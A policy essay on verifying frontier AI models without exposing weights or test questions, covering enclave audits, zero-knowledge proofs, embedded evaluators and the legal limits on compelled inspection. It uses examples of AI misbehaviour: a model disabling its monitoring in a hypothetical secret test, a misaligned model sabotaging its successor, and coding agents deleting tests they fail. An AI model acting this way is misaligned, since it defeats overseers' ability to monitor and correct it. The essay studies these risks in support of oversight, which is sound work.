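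In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) added a public log, where their enclave publishes a signed statement linking fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit an enclave that had no graphics chip. The enclave slowed the model by about 10 per cent compared with the same number of processor cores outside it. The lack of a graphics chip slowed it far more, and the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip.

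Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the price of an ordinary processor with no enclave. Compression also changed what the test measured, since the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version.

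According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), enclave tests still needed significant efficiency improvements to be practical for frontier models. But government interest was growing. In March, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with OpenMined to research confidential testing (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

In August, Google announced the first test involving a company's real secrets in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, gave it questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's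 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

The pilot shows that a large company's lawyers and security staff will accept the arrangement. It is weaker evidence about performance, because Trask and colleagues report neither the running time nor the scores. Their figure for the slowdown, less than 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article.

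Model size is the main obstacle. The 2024 pilot used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such chips even at one byte per weight, and more to do any useful work. The enclave would also have to protect the connections between the chips. The pilot's participants warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal secrets about a model's design.

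The protection in the Google pilot also had gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because replacing Google's proprietary code with functions from open libraries would have taken too much engineering, but it accepted the test anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google also ran the service that checked the enclave's signature, so the evaluators were relying on the company whose model they were testing.

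Enclaves have a history of security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks from 2021, 2024 and 2025, including some that exploit side channels, the indirect clues a chip gives off as it works. In October 2025 another group of researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers recovered keys that Intel enclaves use to sign their software lists, so an attacker could forge a list. Given this attack, it is too optimistic to write, as Trask and colleagues do, that a host could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory.

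The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server, so whose secrets are most at risk depends on who hosts the test. A developer hosting it might be able to steal the questions, but hosting by the regulator exposes the weights, and their loss would be far worse. A data centre independent of both would be safer, although both sides would have to trust its staff. Running the test separately on several manufacturers' chips would make the score harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave could then leak the material.

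### A cryptographic proof of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI tests. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test and generates a proof that the committed weights produced the reported results. A regulator can check the proof without having the weights or trusting any special hardware.

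The method hides the weights but usually reveals the test to the developer, who has to process the questions to generate the proof. South and colleagues used public inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a claimed value on a set of texts, and it also makes those texts public. The method therefore suits published tests whose results a developer might misreport, but it does not stop the developer from training on the questions beforehand.

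Proofs were once practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, as a baseline for a much faster method that relies on weaker assumptions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for open models and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that saves time by proving only a random sample of a model's layers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives figures for the resources FlashProve uses and reports that the layer-sampling prototype does not hide the weights.

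| System | Largest model in these tests | Measured cost | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as a baseline | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds to prove one run; 2.4 seconds to check | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion weights | A single run at this size | No, according to Song |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, about 16 billion active per token | 71 to 93 times as long as reading the text normally | Yes |

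A safety test is small compared with a company's daily use of its models, so these ratios need not make proving one impractical. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents to prove one text of 4,096 tokens. Proving 1,000 of them would take about 26 hours on one graphics chip and cost $64. FlashProve normally proves only the next token after a passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. At its reported speed, 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours.

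Sable is unsuitable for a secret model because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights.

A more general weakness is that these systems prove nothing about the exact model a company runs. Ordinary AI chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the systems substitute a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed on 6.8 to 9.4 per cent of tokens. A regulator could accept differences of that size in a general-knowledge score, but they matter more in a test for a rare and dangerous answer.

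Song's own system checks random samples of the original calculation instead, which gives a looser guarantee. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, though it could lower that limit by having more samples checked. The largest model for which Song reports a complete timing has 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds.

A valid proof can also create a false impression of a model's size. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a company could hide a small model inside a much larger one by filling the extra layers with weights that do almost nothing. The proof is still correct because the large model does give those answers, but the company can produce them using only the computation needed to run the small one. A regulator that used model size to decide which rules apply would therefore need other evidence.

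### A secret test of an unreleased model

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an unreleased model will disable the software that monitors it when doing so would help it finish a task. The regulator has written 200 scenarios and does not want the developer to see them. An enclave is the best fit, because a remote session would reveal the scenarios, and a cryptographic proof normally would too.

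The developer first calculates a hash of the weights and sends it to the regulator. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone with the file can calculate. Changing even one of a trillion weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash.

Both sides check the enclave's software and upload their encrypted material. The developer also reads the regulator's marking program to make sure it returns only the number of failures. The enclave hashes the weights it received, compares the result with the hash the developer sent, and runs the 200 scenarios. The model disables the monitoring in 34 of them. The enclave signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the test and the score, then deletes everything else.

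The regulator knows that the model failed 17 per cent of the scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample of such situations, the true rate is probably between 12 and 22 per cent. The regulator has not seen the weights or the model's answers, and it could not have learned much about the weights even by cheating, since a score between 0 and 200 carries less than 8 bits of information. In Google's pilot, AVERI staff read and marked the answers themselves, which gives an evaluator a better understanding of why a model failed but reveals more information.

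The developer has not seen the scenarios, so it cannot train the model on them. It could still learn something about them by adjusting the model and having it tested again. After 50 attempts, the best-scoring version might have come out ahead only because it happens to suit those 200 scenarios. The regulator should therefore limit the number of attempts or replace some of the scenarios each time.

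The hash ties the score to one set of weights, so if the developer later claims that a different model earned the score, the hashes will not match. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its filters and the code that runs it, so the signed statement should include hashes of those too. The statement also goes out of date quickly, because any further training changes the hash of the weights. The regulator cannot tell from the new hash whether the developer corrected a trivial fault or trained the model to attack computer networks.

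### Proving which model staff use

The signed statement shows that a model with a particular hash was tested, but not that employees use that model. A developer may have hundreds of saved versions, including the helpful-only ones that comply with any request. It could submit a cautious version for testing and give its researchers a different one. Companies already choose among versions for public rankings. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one frontier lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, and published the best result.

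Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial solution designed for customers. The model that answers their questions also runs in an enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the public log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model. A developer could set up the same system for its staff, but the statements would cover only the requests sent through it. If an engineer ran another model on an ordinary server, the log would not record it.

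A regulator could also choose past answers at random and require the developer to prove that the committed model produced them. If 5 per cent of logged answers came from an undeclared model, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. That works only if the log is complete, and a company that wanted to hide a model would keep that model's answers out of the log. Song also notes that such a proof shows that the company holds a valid calculation, but not which machine performed it or when.

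Other methods rely on what the regulator can observe. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes techniques that might detect a change in a model's weights from its answers alone, though researchers do not yet know how reliable they are. The paper also suggests accounting for how a company used its computing power, which would limit the size of any model it could have trained in secret. This accounting would be more useful against a large undeclared model than against a modified copy of the declared one, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power.

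An inspector could instead visit without warning, pick a server that is running an AI agent and calculate the hash of the weights in its memory. This comes closest to answering the question, but the inspector would have to know where all the servers are, and the answer would be valid only for that day.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Even if a regulator could prove which model staff use, it would know little about how they use it. The same weights could summarise documents for one team and start training runs for another. Both teams' models would have the same hash and the same score on any test that did not reproduce each team's setup.

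Charnock and colleagues want developers to report facts about usage and governance. Most of these facts, including the amount of human review, are not in the weights. A company may also forbid certain uses, such as letting a model modify its own weights or read customers' data unsupervised, but a regulator cannot tell from the model whether staff obey those rules.

A secret test in an enclave may not show whether a company uses safeguards when it runs the model internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A model could pass the test with monitoring on, then spend the next month writing training code with it off. A regulator would need access records, interviews with staff, or someone working inside the company to discover this.

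## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with staff-like access, can check whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how managers respond to an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test shortly before release comes too late for some dangers, because a misaligned model could already have sabotaged its successor inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, since OpenAI had not intended to release the main model involved, so there would have been no pre-release test.

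### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic has given outsiders the widest access so far. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* that the team had six members. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

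METR had in fact started in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

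OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, safety tests and internal use among the areas it will examine.
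- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's in-house tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, starting in early December.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to find problems during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it resembles contract work.

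The two companies' terms compare as follows:

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risk reports, and how far AI speeds up its research | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Access | Like that of employees | Selected models, data and records; Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its own reports, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
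| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | METR's first report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Ending | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months; no law obliges OpenAI to continue |

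The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for internal use. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work with at least one such model, but the public report will cover only released ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions, will receive the full findings, but no regulator will.

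Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

### The dispute over publication

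In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals.

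The companies' demands may have softened quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new ones.

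Anthropic's reply does not fit all of its earlier work with METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published a week after the Reuters story, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. They had agreed to the work before the October terms took effect. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, but an evaluator who knows that a veto exists may still write more cautiously.

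Reuters described two safeguards under discussion, and both could make the evaluations worse. One was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a training recipe, but an engineer might be less candid about a safety failure with a colleague in the room. The developer could reduce this problem by logging file access and keeping observers out of interviews.

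The other proposal was to ban evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to individuals, METR could still send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. METR already restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies, and few other groups have comparable experience. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

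### Why evidence of risk is often a trade secret

A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. This overlap is especially likely with automated AI research. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI is speeding up a company's progress needs to separate AI's effect from that of extra chips and staff, so the evidence includes figures on computing power, hiring and training results. A competitor could use the same figures to estimate the company's plans.

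Training methods present a similar difficulty. Suppose a developer rewards coding agents for finishing tasks quickly, and the agents learn to delete tests they would otherwise fail. The reward scheme led to the cheating, but it may also be why the developer's agents are faster than its competitors'. If the developer redacts the scheme, readers learn that the agents cheat but cannot tell whether other companies' agents are likely to do the same.

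Anthropic's August risk report shows how much such a gap can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

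METR could publish that criticism, which is evidence that the arrangement gave it some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

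Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers still have to take on trust much of METR's reasoning about the pace of research. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could not discuss, and it warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

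*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing only verdicts is a poor basis for AI safety because the science is too immature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator cannot check a company against a standard as an accountant would. Outside scientists need the evidence to work out what the standard should be. The argument is strong for results about how models behave, which other researchers can interpret and challenge, but weaker for a figure such as a company's chip count, which an evaluator can check without much scientific judgement.

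These agreements show that at least two developers can let outsiders examine internal work without handing over model weights. METR's study of research speed relied on interviews and company data, while OpenAI gives Transluce devices and workspace on site. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the five assessments, METR's stay at Anthropic, has produced a full report, and both companies chose which evaluators to admit. Control over publication also remains disputed, and the redactions in METR's report show that the dispute can continue even after a developer gives up its veto.

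### What bank examiners have that evaluators lack

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work for long periods inside the largest American banks. The examiners are a useful precedent because banks, like AI developers, hold valuable secrets and can harm people who never dealt with them. However, the two groups are similar mostly in that both work inside the companies they assess.

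A bank cannot refuse an examination. Under the National Bank Act, federal examiners may inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. If examiners find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, but unlike OpenAI with Transluce's staff, they do not hire the examiners or approve them by name.

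*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and that METR has too few staff. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the October terms, but those terms gave METR no legal power. METR can publish a warning, or withdraw and explain why, but it cannot stop a training run.

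Legal power does not guarantee that examiners will use it well. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

Bank examiners also work under much stricter secrecy rules than METR does. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination reports, and even the bank normally needs permission to reveal what its report contains. An examiner who discloses the names of borrowers without authority can go to prison for up to a year. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. METR's duties come mainly from its contracts, so a developer whose secrets leaked would usually have to sue.

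Banks have another protection that would help AI developers. If a bank shows its regulator a confidential memo from its lawyers, federal law preserves the bank's right to withhold the memo from everyone else. A developer that showed such a memo to METR might lose that right, and someone suing the developer could then demand a copy. A confidentiality contract cannot override a court order for an evaluator's notes. Congress could extend the banking rule to AI evaluators, which would give developers a reason to share more.

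But copying the banking system in full would keep evaluators' reports from the public, because bank examination reports stay secret, although regulators publish most formal orders against banks. METR has less power than a bank examiner, but anyone can read its conclusions. A law could combine the two approaches by giving evaluators a right of access, requiring them to send their full findings to an agency, and letting them publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

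### If the law required access

The law that Amodei proposes would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which raises a constitutional question. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. The current agreements avoid the question because companies consent to the search by inviting evaluators in, but a company that must admit an evaluator or pay a fine has not consented.

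Inspectors usually need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an electrical and plumbing contractor in Idaho turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. This kind of warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case. An agency can get one without suspecting a violation if it shows that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as inspecting every company in an industry once a year.

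The main exception is for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners have little reason to expect privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the law met three conditions:

- The government had a substantial interest in regulating the industry, since junkyards are a market for stolen cars.
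- Inspections without a warrant were necessary, because thieves can move parts quickly.
- The law was a good enough substitute for a warrant, because it told owners what to expect and limited the time, place and scope of inspections.

The Supreme Court kept the exception narrow in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could spend six months in jail. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and because general rules on licences and cleanliness did not make them closely regulated. Lower courts have added other industries,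 including commercial trucking.

A state would have a better argument about AI than Los Angeles had about hotels. It could cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of an inherent risk. It could also cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation can qualify. The Court gave nuclear power as its example of a new industry that might be too dangerous to leave out.

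But regulation also has to be extensive, and present state laws mostly require frontier developers to write reports, so a court would probably not treat AI development as closely regulated. That could change if Congress adopted licences and detailed safety rules like those that already govern nuclear plants. Federal rules require nuclear plants to give resident inspectors access equivalent to that of regular employees, which is close to what Anthropic has promised METR. But plant operators accept the inspectors as part of holding a licence.

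Even in a closely regulated industry, a right to look at anything at any time would be hard to justify under *Burger*. The law would need to specify which records and systems inspectors may examine, how often and for what purpose. Those limits would also help protect trade secrets, because an inspector checking whether monitoring was switched on would have no right to look through designs for the next model.

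### Review before the search

Legislators can satisfy *Patel* without showing that AI development is a closely regulated industry, as long as a business can ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Court expected few businesses to object, so most inspections would go ahead without a hearing.

Suppose an agency wants a month of access logs for an unreleased model, along with the records of the system that monitors it. The agency sends the developer a written order. The developer has five working days to object and must preserve the records during that time. If it objects, a judge asks whether the agency has the power to investigate the subject, whether the records are relevant and whether the demand is too broad. These tests favour the agency, but the judge could still narrow the order or require inspectors to read the most sensitive files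 on the developer's premises.

Advance notice would defeat some inspections, because a company could remove an undeclared model from a server within minutes. For an unannounced visit, an agency could ask a judge for a warrant without telling the developer. The agency would have to identify the place and systems it wanted to inspect, so a warrant suits a single visit better than months of daily access. The law could give an embedded evaluator the right to be present and make requests, and send any disputed request to a judge.

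The Fourth Amendment might apply even if the evaluators were private rather than government officials. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways conducted under federal rules. A court might similarly treat an evaluator as an agent of the government if the law required the developer to let the evaluator in and the findings went to a regulator. The argument would be weaker under the Illinois law, because the developer chooses its own auditor.

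Requiring developers to admit private evaluators could also raise another form of the takings objection. California had given union organisers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this took the farmers' property because it removed their right to keep outsiders off their land. A developer could argue that a law giving METR the right to work in its offices also takes its property, even if METR never discloses a secret.

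The Court distinguished ordinary health and safety inspections, particularly those the government makes a condition of a licence or permit. A state would therefore be less likely to lose a legal challenge if evaluators worked under an agency's direction and inspected only for safety. If it did lose, it might owe only the value of the access, which for a few desks would be small compared with the value of a stolen training method.

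## A narrow reporting duty tested against each objection

Admitting evaluators to a developer's offices is a demanding way to learn how it uses its models. A lighter option is to require the largest developers to report a few figures about automated AI research to the federal government in confidence. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes such a duty in enough detail to test it against all seven objections.

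The rest of the blueprint goes much further. The government would set binding safety standards, examine whether developers meet them and have the power to halt work in an emergency. The group considers these parts inseparable from the reporting duty, but they raise different legal problems, so this section tests the reporting duty by itself first.

### What developers would file

The duty would apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The blueprint counts internal use as deployment, so a developer could not avoid its obligations by keeping a model in-house.

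The timetable follows the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which require public companies to report every quarter and soon after major events. A covered developer would report how far it has automated its research, in four broad categories, every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. The core figures would be ones an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the resulting outputs that a person examines. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI did, would only supplement them.

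Each filing would also describe human review using a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The test covers whether people can and do step in before the AI's work feeds into later research, whether the volume and speed of that work leave time to check each action, whether supervisors have enough information, and whether the review rules keep people in control of decisions.

The filings would go to a federal regulator, possibly the Commerce Department, and would stay confidential. Developers would publish summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the regulator would publish an annual report combining all developers' figures. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for errors it corrected in good faith or solely for a truthful disclosure. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the developer's internal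 records or send an accredited private firm to do so.

Senior officials could separately order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court decided, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

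In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presented the group's framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. A week later, in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asked whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline counts as AI improving itself, and whether it counts if the agent runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica was writing about proposals to pause such work, but a developer filling in a quarterly report would need the same answers.

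### The seven objections

Rivals could learn a good deal from the share of computing power that a developer gives to autonomous agents, so the duty survives the trade-secret objection only if that figure stays confidential. With so few developers covered, exact totals in the annual report could reveal a developer's share, so the regulator would have to publish broad ranges instead.

The takings claim is also weak as long as the statute promises secrecy and the regulator keeps the promise. But the blueprint lets the regulator raise its standards for everyone after one developer demonstrates a stronger safety measure. If the regulator learned of the measure from a confidential filing, that developer could bring a claim like Monsanto's. The regulator could reduce this risk by specifying the result developers must achieve and letting them choose the method.

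A requirement to report figures privately to an agency is among the easiest kinds of compelled speech to defend. The oversight test is more vulnerable because whether a supervisor has "sufficient" information is partly a matter of opinion. The public summaries are also more vulnerable because some will describe models that no customer can use. Congress could protect the reporting requirement by putting it in a separate section, but no court has decided which level of scrutiny applies.

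A developer that reports after the event never has to stop an experiment, so the reporting duty does not itself restrain research. Another part of the blueprint might, because it says a developer should halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. Such a halt could last much longer than 72 hours, since the 72-hour limit on emergency orders does not clearly apply to it.

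The reporting duty should have only a modest chilling effect, because it falls on companies and allows for honest mistakes. The regulator would have to define "autonomous" and "material" clearly, or cautious developers might avoid borderline experiments. Developers might also measure less, because even a truthful filing could help show that they had broken their own safety frameworks.

The objection about legal authority disappears only if Congress enacts the duty. The blueprint would put the broad categories in the statute and let the regulator set the measurement rules and deadlines, an express delegation of the kind *Loper Bright* accepts. But the blueprint is a policy document, and a badly drafted bill could bring the objection back.

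The routine figures contain no model weights and need not describe training methods, so a leak would do limited damage. The duty withstands the security objection if the regulator protects the files well and deletes old ones. Material-change filings are riskier because they must list any safety responses the change triggered, which could reveal a weakness before the developer has fixed it.

### Changing one feature at a time

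The reporting duty does well partly because it combines several cautious choices. Changing any one of them strengthens at least one objection:

| Change | Main objection that returns | Other objections that grow stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Public instead of confidential | Lost trade secrets | Taking, compelled speech |
| Methods instead of outcomes | Taking | Lost trade secrets, security |
| Prior approval instead of notice | Restraint of research | Chilling effects |
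| Every laboratory instead of the few largest | Chilling effects | Compelled speech |
| Agency rule instead of statute | Lack of legal authority | Lost trade secrets |

A bill before Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, shows what the first two changes could look like. It would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must disclose to the commission and to the public, including a summary of the training data and how the model is trained (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, although the group's own blueprint would keep most filings confidential.

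The bill may be easier to defend as a rule about products, because people who use a model have an interest in how its developer made it. That argument is much weaker for a research system that the company never releases. If a developer had to publish quarterly figures on such a system, its competitors would be among those most interested in them.

Asking about methods causes problems even when the answers are confidential. A developer could answer "What share of your experiments did AI agents choose?" with a number that a competitor could not use to build anything. Answering "How do the agents choose them?" might require the developer to describe its most valuable algorithm. The second answer would be far more useful to a hacker who stole it, or to a competitor that hired the official who had read it.

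Notice and approval differ mainly in timing. If a developer discovered on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agents had taken over a large part of its research, it would have to file a notice by Friday 5 March, and the agents could keep working. Under an approval rule with a 30-day review, they might have to stop until the end of the month. A court would then ask whether the regulator had clear standards and a firm deadline. Amodei's proposed waiting period raises the same issue.

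Congress is already considering stronger measures than a notice requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but this requirement would not by itself restrict in-house research. The draft SAFE AI Act would restrict that research by having government evaluators test models before internal use. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

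Extending the duty to every laboratory would burden people who pose little of the risk it addresses. A doctoral student who left a coding agent running overnight on a small language model might have to record its computing time and work out how many of its outputs someone had checked. Some students would do the experiment by hand or drop it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) similarly warns that defining frontier AI too broadly would impose unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. A state or agency defending the duty under the First Amendment would also struggle to show that it needed thousands of such reports.

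If an agency imposed the same duty by rule, developers could repeat most of the arguments against the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The promise of secrecy would also be weaker, because an agency cannot create a new statutory exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, and a later administration could repeal the rule. But a statute may still be slow to take effect. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

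### Covering companies instead of models

Lawmakers can decide who must report based on the model or on the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend basing the decision on the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Their sample rule would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

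They argue that the computing power used in training has become a poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was almost certainly below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better with more time to work on an answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

Automated AI research makes a model threshold even harder to apply. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should count because a covered model helped to create it, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. Neither question arises if the law covers the company instead of particular models.

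The reporting duty also avoids having to define a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain and reconnect their systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals and when it makes a major decision likely to greatly increase capability or add a substantial risk of severe harm. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation has a similar timetable. The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) had already recommended focusing on developers, because a system's abilities now come from a combination of models, surrounding software and computing power.

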